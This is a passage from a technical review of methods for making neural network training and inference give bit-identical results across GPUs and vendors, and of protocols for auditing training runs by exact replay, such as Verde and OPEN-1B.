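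The structures themselves barely moved. An exploratory analysis suggests that the top two candidates often had almost equal scores, so a small rounding difference could swap them. A prediction counted as correct if the small molecule was within 2 ångströms of its true position and passed validity checks. Between 3.3 and 3.7% of predictions switched between correct and incorrect, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the seed. This could still mislead someone comparing models, because with five seeds the overall success rate differed between platforms by up to 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 13.3).

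Pazienza removed most of the disagreement between chips by running the main part of the network in FP32 and using the most precise setting for matrix products. Neither change was enough alone, but with both, all five TPUs and GPUs agreed on nearly every prediction.

Language models are more sensitive, because rounding differences can change any of the thousands of tokens in a long answer. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of questions using an A100, an L40S and an H100. With ordinary BF16 arithmetic and greedy decoding, the answers to between 31% and 100% of the questions in each set differed between at least two of the GPUs.

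They also found a cause unrelated to hardware. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so runs on different days received different inputs. In one case, this alone made 37.6% of the answers differ between GPUs. A checker has to rule out such causes before attributing a difference to the chip.

### Using only operations that match

RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, makes each operation return the same bits on every chip it supports. Donaghy and colleagues, who used it to train OPEN-1B, describe the choices this requires:

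- Every sum uses one fixed order, whatever order the hardware would prefer.
- Multiplication and addition stay separate, so the result never depends on whether a compiler fuses them.
- Subnormals become zero on all chips, because Apple's GPUs do this anyway.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and the number's position in the sequence, not on how many threads share the work.

The general method is to find the most restrictive chip and make the others behave like it. This slows every chip somewhat, including the developer's. RepOps runs on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on x86 and ARM CPUs, but Donaghy and colleagues don't list AMD GPUs as supported. RepOps covers training as well as inference, with its own versions of common loss functions, optimizers and backward passes. Another library, RepDL, also makes training and inference bitwise reproducible on CPUs and GPUs, according to Pazienza,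 who doesn't name the vendors.

Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse has a narrower purpose. It replaces only the matrix multiplications in a language model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic during inference. Its kernels follow four rules:

- They never use tensor cores. The GPU's ordinary cores do the work, using FP32 fused multiply-adds as the IEEE standard defines them.
- They never autotune. The shape of the matrices alone determines the settings.
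- They split long sums into a number of pieces that depends only on the length of the sum, then add the pieces in order.
- They give a request the same result at every batch size up to 64.

Each rule removes a difference that is easy to overlook. For example, a kernel that splits sums to keep the whole GPU busy would use 2 pieces on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100 for the same matrix, because these chips have different numbers of processor units. Turning off TF32 in PyTorch does not affect kernels written in Triton, which still use tensor cores unless the programmer sets the precision of each multiplication separately.

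ReproFuse fuses multiplication and addition, while RepOps performs them separately. Either choice can produce the same bits on different chips if every chip follows it, but the two libraries' results will not match. A checker therefore has to use the same library as the developer.

In a direct test of seven matrix products, ReproFuse gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 every time. It does not control attention, normalization or sampling, and vLLM can pick different kernels for these operations on different GPUs. In one case, Cooper and colleagues traced a changed token to the first attention layer, where the H100's output differed from the other two GPUs' by about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

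### More precision or identical bits

LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, reduces rounding differences but doesn't remove them. It stores weights in BF16 to save memory, converts them to FP32 for each calculation, and then calls the ordinary matrix library, which still adds in a different order on each GPU. The results therefore differ, but usually by too little to change a token.

Judged by the text alone, the two methods look almost equally good. LayerCast's text differed between GPUs for at most 0.51% of questions in any of the 12 combinations of model and question set. ReproFuse's differed for one question in total. An auditor who compares internal values would see a much larger gap. Cooper and colleagues compared the difference between the top two scores at each token, and counted how often it was bitwise identical on two GPUs:

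| GPUs compared | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and L40S | 4.0% | 98.4% |
| H100 and either of the others | 2.3% | 9.6% |

With attention left out, only 9.6% of tokens had matching scores on the H100, although almost every answer had the same text. A check that required matching scores would therefore reject about nine in ten tokens from an honest run.

Cooper and colleagues argue that no amount of extra precision can make exact matching unnecessary, even for text. About 1% of tokens had top scores within 0.1 of each other, and about one in 10,000 had scores within 0.001. Making the rounding differences ten times smaller therefore changes about a tenth as many tokens, but some tokens still change however small the differences get. LayerCast's failure rate may be low enough for most users, but it is too high for exact-match verification because the bits almost never match.

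ReproFuse was also faster than LayerCast in all 36 tests. LayerCast took 1.17 to 1.43 times as long on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as long on the L40S. LayerCast reads FP32 copies of the weights, which are twice the size of the BF16 weights that ReproFuse reads and converts inside the kernel.

But LayerCast is a slow baseline. ReproFuse's kernels took 2.4 times as long as the same kernels using TF32 tensor cores on matrices typical of generating text, and 5.6 times as long on those typical of processing prompts. Outside its tensor cores, the H100 in these tests can perform at most 51.2 trillion FP32 operations per second, about a tenth of the 527 trillion that cuBLAS reached in BF16 in the LLM-42 study. Without tensor cores, the cheaper L40S was faster than the H100 on four of the five matrix multiplications that Cooper and colleagues timed in a generation step with 32 requests.

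ReproFuse could in principle work on any chip that implements fused multiply-adds correctly, but Cooper and colleagues have tested it only on NVIDIA GPUs and call matching results across vendors an open problem. Khattak and colleagues found that AMD's matrix cores process FP32 inputs as a chain of fused multiply-adds, one product at a time, in all three generations they tested. If that holds for the order in which ReproFuse adds its terms, an AMD GPU might be able to produce the same bits while still using its matrix cores. Tensor cores can add integers exactly, so a model that uses integer arithmetic can still use them.

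### Imitating one chip on another

Imitation leaves the original run alone. The developer uses ordinary fast kernels, and the checker reproduces their rounding on whatever hardware is available.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's tensor cores bit for bit, using an ordinary processor. It covers the GPU generations that include the A100, L40S and H100. In 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, every bit of its output matched the GPU's. The researchers have not yet connected it to a real model, and attention would need more work.

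It is also very slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, depending on the number format and the GPU being imitated. An H100 would need about a quarter of a millisecond at the speed cuBLAS reached in the LLM-42 study, so the imitation takes nearly 200,000 times as long. The matrix multiplications needed to run a four-billion-parameter model on one 6,000-token text would take nearly five hours. Badash and colleagues have not optimized the program and suggest that a version using integer arithmetic on a GPU would be faster.

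Cankaya imitated a complete model, Qwen3-4B. His program has to copy every step that affects rounding:

1. It looks up which kernel cuBLAS uses for each matrix shape, and follows that kernel's order of addition.
2. It aligns, cuts and adds each group of products as the GPU's tensor cores would.
3. It takes exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots from stored results. For exponentials, Cankaya recorded the GPU's answer to every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table.
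4. It rounds numbers to BF16 wherever the GPU would write them to memory in that format.

The compiler's choices can also change the bits. In one step of attention, NVIDIA's compiler fuses a multiplication with an addition from another part of the code, so the program rounds once there instead of twice.

Cankaya compared the results with real GPUs running kernels from cuBLAS and from CUTLASS, an open NVIDIA library:

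| Part of the model | GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, CUTLASS | A100, L40, L40S and H100 | All bits matched |
| Feed-forward block, cuBLAS | A100, L40S and H100 | All bits matched, except on the H100 with a 100-token text |
| Attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | All of about 71 million values matched |
| Whole forward pass, 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | All bits matched |

The largest of these tests covered a feed-forward block on 8,000 tokens, and about 373 million intermediate values matched on the A100. The exception on the H100 came from nvjet, a family of closed kernels that cuBLAS sometimes uses for short texts. Cankaya had not worked out the order in which these kernels add numbers, and 37.9% of the values in one matrix multiplication differed.

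He argues that checking would be practical because a checker needs to replay only a random sample, though he did not measure how long a check would take. If a fraction p of a provider's records is false, the chance that k replays include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 replays give a 96% chance. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and texts of 6,000 tokens, he estimates that these replays take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three large server processors could do that much ordinary arithmetic in a day. He expects imitation to need at least ten times as many processors, or about 30.

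That estimate depends on a program much faster than Hawkeye. At Hawkeye's measured speed, finishing the same work in a day would take about 16,000 M4 Pro chips. For Cankaya's figure to hold, each server processor would have to imitate a GPU more than 500 times as fast as Hawkeye does on one M4 Pro. Better code and larger processors could close much of this gap, but the claim that a few dozen processors are enough still needs to be tested by measurement.

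### Which chips the methods cover

None of the methods has matched a complete language model across NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Most of the tests behind them used NVIDIA hardware:

| Method | Supported or tested hardware | Argued for but not tested |
|---|---|---|
| RepOps, Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, x86 and ARM processors | None named |
| ReproFuse, Cooper and colleagues | A100, L40S and H100, linear layers only | Any chip with correct FP32 fused multiply-adds |
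| Hawkeye, Badash and colleagues | NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 generations, matrix products only | Other vendors |
| Cankaya's program | A100, L40, L40S and H100, with attention and the full model on the A100 only | AMD GPUs and mixture-of-experts models |

Cankaya bases his case for AMD on existing models of its matrix cores. Khattak and colleagues checked theirs against ten million sets of random inputs, and the bits matched. However, those models cover only single instructions. To imitate a language model running on an AMD GPU, someone would also have to work out the kernels in AMD's libraries, the compiler's choices, and the chip's approximate functions. Cankaya expects mixture-of-experts models to be easier, because his program already handles every kind of calculation in the code for one of them.

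Training is harder to imitate. Neither Hawkeye nor Cankaya's program covers a complete backward pass, where many ordinary training kernels use atomic additions. The developer would first have to switch to deterministic kernels, even if the checker did everything else.

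## Using exact sums so that order does not matter

The order of addition matters only because computers round intermediate sums. If a computer rounds only the final total, every order gives the same bits on any number of GPUs and any chip. FoldAttention's backward pass already uses this idea by converting gradient contributions to integers before adding them. Applying it to a whole model used to be far too slow. Training in 4-bit numbers changes this, because sums of such short numbers often fit exactly in the arithmetic tensor cores already use.

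### Wide accumulators and binned sums

The most thorough method stores the running total in an accumulator wide enough to hold every bit of every possible term. Ulrich Kulisch proposed a 4,288-bit accumulator for dot products of 64-bit floating-point numbers. The computer adds each term at the bit positions that match its size and rounds only once, after the last term.

ExBLAS, a library for exact linear algebra, tries to avoid using this accumulator for every term. A computer can work out the rounding error of a floating-point addition with a few extra operations, and that error is itself a floating-point number. ExBLAS keeps the total as a short list of numbers, each holding what the previous one could not. It uses the wide accumulator only when the list is too short or the sum is complete. In *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix Multiplication*, Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues (2016) found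 that this method took up to 12 times as long as ordinary multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU and up to 16 times as long on an AMD one. Their baseline was their own ordinary kernel, and cuBLAS would have been faster.

Exact arithmetic slows a plain sum much less than it slows matrix multiplication. Iakymchuk, Barreda and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments*, put the overhead of reproducible methods at 8% or more for adding up a list. With these methods, multiplying a matrix by a vector takes up to two to four times as long, and multiplying two matrices takes more than ten times as long. A plain sum spends most of its time waiting for numbers from memory, so the processor can do extra arithmetic during the wait. Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, which keeps the arithmetic units busy.

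The ReproBLAS library does less work by not keeping every bit. In *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020) divide the range of possible sizes into fixed bins and split each number at the bin boundaries. In decimal, with bins two digits wide, 5,273.18 becomes 52 hundreds, 73 ones and 18 hundredths. The program adds the pieces in each bin exactly and keeps only the bins for the largest sizes that occur. The largest size does not depend on the order of the numbers, so the result doesn't either. Adding n numbers this way takes about 9n floating-point operations and 3n bitwise operations, while an ordinary sum takes n additions. A language model that used either library for its matrix products also couldn't use tensor cores for them.

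### How CertiSum proves that a sum is exact

CertiSum, a method by Rhyner and colleagues, multiplies on the tensor cores at full speed and then checks whether any rounding could have occurred. If not, it keeps the result.

It works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format that AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can multiply directly. An MXFP4 number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, and each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale. All eight values are multiples of 0.5, so every number in a row is a whole multiple of half the row's smallest scale. Each row can therefore be written as a list of integers times that unit, and the dot product of two rows is a sum of integer products, multiplied at the end by the two rows' units.

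Tensor cores usually add MXFP4 products in FP32, which can represent every integer up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Write aₖ and bₖ for the integers in the two rows, and let

T = |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ|.

If T is less than 2²⁴, no partial sum can reach 2²⁴ in any order or grouping, so FP32 never rounds. T must be a sum of absolute values because a partial sum can be large even when the total is small. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1, but FP32 rounds the first addition back to 16,777,216 and returns 0.

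The proof also requires every unit to stay within FP32's normal range, which the program checks. It assumes that the tensor cores keep at least 24 binary digits when they line up a group of products. Rhyner and colleagues say developers should test this for each kernel and chip. The H100's 8-bit instructions would fail this test because they keep only 13 binary places.

### A certificate for a short dot product

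Suppose each block holds two numbers instead of 32, and a program has to multiply these two rows:

| Row | First block | Second block | Unit | As integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 × (3, −1.5) | 4 × (0.5, 6) | 0.5 | 6, −3, 4, 48 |
| b | 2 × (1, 4) | 0.5 × (−3, 0.5) | 0.25 | 8, 32, −6, 1 |

The integer products are 48, −96, −24 and 48, which add up to −24. Multiplying by the two units gives −24 × 0.5 × 0.25 = −3.

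Calculating T for every output would take a second matrix multiplication, so CertiSum first tries upper bounds that take less work. For each row it records the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). T can't be larger than LₐM_b, MₐL_b or √(QₐQ_b), so the smallest of these is a valid bound.

| Bound | How CertiSum gets it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
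| Row | Smallest of 61 × 32, 48 × 47 and √(2,365 × 1,125) | 1,631 |
| Block | Same three formulas, applied to each block and added up | 514 |
| Tight | T itself, from a second 4-bit multiplication with all signs positive | 216 |

Even the row bound is far below the limit of 16,777,216, so the fast result is exact and the program can stop. If the accumulator had only eight binary digits, the limit would be 256. The row and block bounds would then be too large to prove that the result is exact, but the tight bound would still be small enough.

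CertiSum collects the row statistics while it converts numbers to 4 bits, so checking an output with the row bound takes the same small amount of work however long the sum is.

Certificates fail mainly when the scales within a row differ widely. Suppose both rows have a block whose scale is 1,024 times the smallest in its row, and the two blocks are in the same position. A product of two 6s from those blocks is about 151 million in the common unit, which already exceeds the limit. This is uncommon in practice. When Rhyner and colleagues trained a model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, 24 binary digits were enough for 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs.

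### Recomputing the rest

CertiSum recomputes an uncertified output from the same 4-bit inputs. It can cut the sum into pieces short enough to certify, or add the products in a 64-bit floating-point format with 53 binary digits. If neither is safe, it uses a wide accumulator of 18 pieces of 32 bits each. For attention and nearly all weight gradients, it skips the fast multiplication and uses these exact methods from the start. The exact methods handle 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

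When GPUs share a sum, they exchange unrounded partial sums and merge them exactly. The GPUs must also use the same blocks, because a block's scale depends on which 32 numbers are in it. CertiSum therefore sets the blocks by position in the full matrix, and developers may divide the work only at multiples of 32.

Attention needs further changes. An ordinary kernel rescales its running sums whenever it finds a larger score, so its result depends on the order in which it processes the tokens. CertiSum instead uses a fixed reference for each token. It calculates the weighted sum of the values and the sum of the weights exactly, divides the first by the second, and rounds once.

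The weights come from exponentials, which different chips calculate slightly differently. But CertiSum converts the weights to 4 bits, so the chips only have to produce the same 4-bit value for each weight. On NVIDIA's GB200, the researchers compare each score with a list of thresholds. On AMD's MI350X, they use the chip's exponential instruction, after confirming that it gives the same 4-bit values for every input that can occur. For other functions, both chips use shared lookup tables or explicitly rounded operations.

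### Identical training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs

In experiments published in November 2026, Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on both MI350X and GB200 GPUs, once with web text and once with source code. Each step used a single 4,096-token text. The losses on the two GPU types matched bit for bit at every step, as did fingerprints of the intermediate values and hashes of the final weights and optimizer values, whether training used one GPU or four. With each vendor's own matrix kernels, the losses differed by a median of 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and by at most 13% and 20%.

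They also tested changing the layout every 40 steps, on AMD hardware only. The run moved from one GPU to data parallelism on four, context parallelism on two, tensor parallelism on four, and then data parallelism on two. Its losses, weights and optimizer values matched those of a run that stayed on one GPU. A version with ordinary rounded sums diverged at step 41, right after the first change, and its loss later differed by up to 4.2%.

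The researchers tested batching with Qwen3-8B on 32 questions. CertiSum gave the same replies and log-probabilities whether the questions ran singly, in groups of four, or in groups of four spread over four GPUs. On four GPUs, BF16 with deterministic settings changed 7 of the replies, and the 4-bit version with rounded sums changed all 32. Four-bit models seem especially sensitive to rounding, probably because a tiny difference can push a number to the next 4-bit value, which is far away.

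These runs were short, and even those with changing layouts processed only about 3.3 million tokens, a ten-millionth of what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. The runs started from a trained model, so they don't show how often certificates would succeed in a new model or after months of training. The four-GPU comparison between vendors used a layout in which each GPU computes complete sums, so it did not test whether AMD and NVIDIA GPUs get the same bits when merging partial sums. On thousands of GPUs, exchanging unrounded sums could take up a larger share of each training step.

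### Why exact 4-bit training can be faster than BF16

CertiSum is slower than ordinary 4-bit training but often faster than BF16. The table shows some results on MI350X GPUs, in milliseconds per training step, rounded to the nearest ten. The four-GPU runs use tensor parallelism.

| Model and input | 4-bit, rounded sums | CertiSum | BF16 | Deterministic BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, four texts of 4,096 tokens | 520 | 820 | 940 | 1,110 |
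| Llama-3.1-8B, four GPUs, one text of 16,384 tokens | 440 | 500 | 580 | 740 |
| Qwen3-14B, four GPUs, one text of 16,384 tokens | 720 | 990 | 990 | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-14B, four GPUs, one text of 4,096 tokens | 240 | 410 | 300 | 310 |

On the larger inputs, CertiSum took 11.8 to 60.5% longer per step than a similar 4-bit version with rounded sums, and on smaller inputs 15.4 to 77.3% longer.

Exact sums with 4-bit numbers can still be faster than BF16 because using 4-bit numbers saves so much time. An MXFP4 number takes an average of 4.25 bits, including its share of the scale, instead of 16. Tensor cores also multiply 4-bit numbers at least twice as fast as 8-bit ones. In the first row of the table, switching from BF16 to 4 bits saves a little over 400 milliseconds, and making the sums exact adds back about 300. On small inputs the advantage can disappear, because each multiplication needs extra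 checks and kernel launches that take about the same time whatever its size. The researchers did not measure CertiSum's speed on NVIDIA GPUs.

CertiSum's speed also depends on the training data, which hardly affects ordinary kernels. Its steps took 16 to 22% longer on source code than on web text, while step times for the two inexact versions changed by less than 0.5%. Most of the additional computing time went into certificates, repairs and exact multiplication. CertiSum has more work to do when the numbers in a sum have a wider range of sizes, which may explain the slowdown on code. But code needed slightly fewer repairs than web text in all four setups where the researchers counted them. In the three Qwen setups, code sent more work to the slow wide accumulator, but never more than 0.05% of the total, so the cause is not entirely clear.

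### Integer sums in ordinary serving

Many developers already serve models in INT8, which stores weights and activations (the values that pass between layers) as 8-bit integers. Tensor cores multiply these integers and add the products in a 32-bit integer, so the sum is exact unless it overflows. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, calculates that the models in the study could add 132,104 products without risk of overflow, while their longest sums have 12,288 products.

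Although the sum is exact, the layer's output can still depend on the kernel. To turn the integer back into a real number, the kernel multiplies it by one scale for the token and another for the column of weights. Suppose the sum is 123, the scales are 0.123 and 0.456, and the machine rounds each product to three significant digits. Applying the scales one after the other gives 15.1 and then 6.89. Multiplying the scales together first gives 0.0561, and multiplying the sum by that gives 6.90.

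Chen switched between two INT8 kernels in vLLM on the same GPU and compared 64 generated texts. None matched, even though only a few layer outputs per million differed when both kernels received the same inputs, and never by more than one BF16 step. That share stayed small however long the sums were. With FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, the sums themselves are rounded. The share of differing layer outputs was in the percent range and grew with the length of the sum.

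Scales that are powers of two solve the problem for INT8, because multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent. Barring extremely large or small numbers, both orders then give the same bits. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, tested this on three sizes of Qwen3, again with two kernels on one type of GPU:

| Model | Matching layers, ordinary scales | Matching layers, powers of two | Matching texts, ordinary scales | Matching texts, powers of two | Change in perplexity |
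|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8 of 196 | 196 of 196 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.32% |
| 8B | 10 of 252 | 252 of 252 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | −0.28% |
| 14B | Not measured | Not measured | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.48% |

Only the 14B model's change in perplexity was clearly different from zero. An earlier attempt raised perplexity by 157% because it replaced the scales but kept the 8-bit weights that went with the old ones, so the developer has to quantize the original weights again. Speed was measured only on the 1.7B model, where reading prompts ranged from 9.6% slower to 1.4% faster and generation from 1.6% slower to 0.9% faster. The machine was also running other work, so these small differences may be noise.

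Power-of-two scales also make it easier to find faulty kernels. Chen altered a kernel to truncate instead of round. With ordinary scales, a test that allowed a difference of one BF16 step missed the fault in all 478 cases where the fault changed the output. With power-of-two scales, the test could require identical bits, and it caught the fault in all 494 such cases.

### Running the whole model in integers

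Power-of-two scales make only a model's linear layers reproducible. To get the same bits from different chips, a developer can also replace the remaining floating-point operations, such as softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights) and normalization.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, a program that runs models using exact integer arithmetic. It looks up exponentials in tables and calculates square roots with integers. Given the same 512-token input, Qwen2.5-0.5B produced identical scores on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD x86 processor. Karim also divided GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters, among three machines, and the values after each of its 46 layers matched those from a single machine. The three-machine run took more than ten minutes, including setup, to produce a seven-token answer.

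In the smaller model, tritify's most probable token matched the floating-point version's at 509 of 512 positions. This accuracy comes partly from using about 19 bits per weight, which makes the model 25% larger than its BF16 version. Karim does not claim that tritify is faster than floating-point software, and has compared a CPU with a GPU on only one matrix product. Tritify is not batch invariant, because its scales depend on the largest value in a group of numbers.

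An 8-bit model can also run entirely in integers. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) reports a perplexity of 7.5803 for an integer version of Llama-3.1-8B, within 0.0349, or about 0.5%, of the 16-bit original. A simple integer approximation of softmax and normalization made the model's internal values diverge until the output was meaningless, so the developers had to give these functions 16-bit inputs.

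Integer code can give different results on different processors. One x86 instruction adds pairs of products in 16 bits and returns 32,767 if the sum is any larger. Two products of 255 and 127 add up to 64,770, so the instruction would return 32,767 instead. But *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports matching integer sums in every layer of two image classifiers on two ARM processors that used different instructions.

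An integer model also computes a different function from the BF16 model it came from, as *Sable* (2026) points out. An auditor can't use it to check replies that a provider generated in BF16, so the provider has to serve the integer version. Making that version more precise may require much more computation. In Sable's system, which produces cryptographic proofs of inference, a more precise softmax would make proofs take 1.30 times as long for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 1.68 times as long for texts of 16,000.

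### Where low precision helps and where it stops

Low precision makes exact sums easier to compute because the products take up fewer digits of the accumulator. For FP32, *AWE* (Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) divides 2²⁴ by the largest possible product to find how many terms always add up exactly. The table applies the same reasoning to three formats, counting products in the smallest unit and assuming that all numbers in a row share one scale.

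| Format | Largest product | Accumulator | Terms that always add exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 144 | FP32 | 116,508 |
| INT8, in Chen's models | 16,256 | 32-bit integer | 132,104 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | About 53 billion | FP32 | No guarantee |

FP8 does so badly because its numbers range from 1/512 to 448. Many real sums would still pass, since few contain such extremes. Rhyner and colleagues expect their method to work for MXFP8, the 8-bit format with shared scales, but with fewer certificates and more recomputation. NVIDIA's NVFP4 also fits in principle, though it needs its own bounds and kernels. They have not tested the method on either format.

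INT8 may become harder to use on new hardware. According to Hayashi and colleagues, the newest tensor cores in NVIDIA's B300 no longer have the INT8 instruction. They show how to use 4-bit tensor cores for exact INT8 multiplication instead, by splitting each integer into base-13 digits. For example, 100 is 8 × 13 − 4, and a 4-bit format can store both 8 and −4 if its values are doubled. Their method reduces the number of 4-bit multiplications needed for each INT8 multiplication from nine to six. They do not report how long it takes on a GPU.

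A training step also adds numbers outside matrix products and attention. The loss includes a sum over the whole vocabulary, and many developers limit the size of the gradient, which requires summing the squares of all its entries. A developer has to merge these sums exactly too, or calculate them in the same order on every layout, because a single operation that rounds differently on another chip is enough to make the results differ.

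Exact sums don't restore the accuracy that a model loses when its numbers are rounded to 4 bits. Rhyner and colleagues cite earlier work in which MXFP4 training came close to BF16 quality, but their own experiments compare only bits and speed, not the quality of trained models. A developer who already trains in 4 bits can get matching results across vendors by adding 11.8 to 60.5% to the running time. By their figures, replay across different hardware in OPEN-1B, which was trained partly in 8-bit integers, takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as BF16. A developer who uses BF16 might save time by switching to CertiSum, but would first have to find out whether 4-bit training harms the model. The switch also has to come before the run starts, because exact sums would not reproduce the bits of a run that used rounded sums.

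## Auditing a training run by exact replay

When a training run can be reproduced bit for bit, an outsider can check a claim about it by rerunning part of it and comparing hashes. The developer publishes the data, the code, checkpoints of the full training state, and a hash of the state for every step. To check a step, an auditor loads the state from just before it, runs the step on the published data, and hashes the resulting state. The step passes only if that hash matches the published one.

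The developer has to publish the hashes before anyone chooses which steps to check, so that it can't later change the recorded states without detection. A hash alone doesn't prove that a state is genuine, because a developer can hash a false one just as easily.

Different auditors can check different steps. If every step passes, and each starts from the state where the previous one ended, the final weights must follow from the initial ones. But a match shows only that the developer followed the published recipe. If the published data contain poisoned documents, the replay will reproduce their effect exactly.

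### Finding the first disputed operation

If two companies run the same training job and end with different hashes, at least one of them is wrong, and someone has to find out which without running the whole job a third time.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a protocol for auditing a training run by replay. A client pays two or more companies to do the same job, and a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, settles any disagreement. If at least one company is honest, the referee will accept its result. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed the underlying idea for ordinary processors in 2013. If two runs start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step where they differ, and the referee needs to redo only that step.

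The simplest way to find the step is bisection. The referee compares the hashes halfway through the run, keeps the half in which the disagreement began, and repeats. For a run of 8,000 steps this takes about 13 rounds. Verde needs fewer, because hashes are tiny and the companies can send many at once. With 20 hashes per round, the search might go like this:

| Round | Spacing of the hashes | Last match | First mismatch |
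|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 steps | Step 5,200 | Step 5,600 |
| 2 | 20 steps | Step 5,340 | Step 5,360 |
| 3 | 1 step | Step 5,346 | Step 5,347 |

The companies save checkpoints during training only at the wide spacing of the first round. This avoids hashing every step, which took about 15 seconds at a time for an eight-billion-parameter model on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. After the first round, both companies rerun the disputed 400 steps with closer checkpoints, and after the second they rerun 20. That is 420 steps, or about 5% of the job. With N checkpoints per round, the rerun share is

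1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …,

which is never more than 1/(N − 1). Raising N to 100 lowers it to about 1%, but takes five times the storage. For the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in FP32, that means 3.2 TB instead of 640 GB, and the optimizer's values would triple both figures.

The referee has found that the companies' results match after step 5,346 but differ after step 5,347. Rerunning all of step 5,347 would still take a large GPU and a checkpoint of many gigabytes, so Verde continues the search inside that step.

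A training step is a graph of operations in a fixed order: the matrix products and normalizations of the forward pass, their counterparts in the backward pass, and the weight updates. For every operation, each company writes an entry with the operation's name, the sources of its inputs, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. A Merkle tree combines the entries by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The company already gave this hash for the step in the earlier rounds. The referee checks that the entries produce the same hash, which stops a company from changing its account, and then looks for the first entry where the companies differ.

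| What differs | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | Compares both entries with the model the client specified |
| The hash of an input from the checkpoint | Asks for a proof that the input belongs to the Merkle tree both companies accepted |
| The hash of an input from an earlier operation | Looks up that operation's output, on which both companies agreed |
| The hash of an output | Runs the operation on the agreed inputs |

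Only the last case requires arithmetic. Even the largest operation in a language model can be split into matrix-vector products that need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that settling a dispute this way takes the referee about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The client, however, pays for the job at least twice, and if all the companies collude, the referee accepts a wrong result. Honest companies also have to get identical bits on whatever GPUs they own, or the search will find a harmless rounding difference and the referee will blame one of them for it. RepOps, the library of operations that match across chips, supported only one GPU and FP32 in the early version that Arun and colleagues used. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with it took 67% longer than with PyTorch on an A100, and 374% longer on the older T4. Cryptographic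 proofs of training need no second company, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as long as the program itself.

### Logging the rounding decisions

The earlier protocol in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* handles different GPUs by recording how numbers were rounded. It too uses a Merkle tree and a binary search to find the disputed step. The trainer calculates in a 64-bit format and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. The 64-bit results differ between GPUs only in their last digits, so rounding removes almost every difference.

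Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer's GPU gives 0.4499 and the auditor's gives 0.4501, rounding to one decimal place produces 0.4 for the trainer and 0.5 for the auditor. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor also rounds down, so both get 0.4.

The auditor can't follow the trainer's rounding direction every time. If the trainer has 0.4001 and the auditor has 0.3999, both round to 0.4, but an auditor told to round down, as the trainer did, would get 0.3. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for results close to the midpoint between two rounded values and writes "ignore" for the others.

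With these logs, an image classifier and the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained to identical weights on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, which the paper attributes to writing the log, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The size of the log limits the method. One GPT-2 step on 512 tokens produced a 20 MB compressed log, and the auditor used only about 20 of its entries. At the same rate per token, a typical OPEN-1B training step of 4.7 million tokens would produce more than 180 GB, and a larger model would produce more.

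The log also lets a dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's GPU choose among 2ⁿ models, by finding n rounding decisions that could go either way and trying both directions for each. The paper argues that this could not plant an arbitrary backdoor, because the data and settings stay fixed. Operations that always add in one order need no log, so they don't give the trainer this choice.

### How OPEN-1B makes every step replayable

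Donaghy and colleagues call OPEN-1B the first fully auditable open-source language model. It has 1.61 billion parameters, and they trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100s for 27.8 days. They released the data, the training code, a hash for every step, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program that replays the work of all 48 GPUs on one machine.

The replay has to use the same text in the same order. OPEN-1B defines its training data as one long sequence of windows, each with 4,097 tokens, and three random number generators with fixed seeds determine that sequence:

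- One picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or code.
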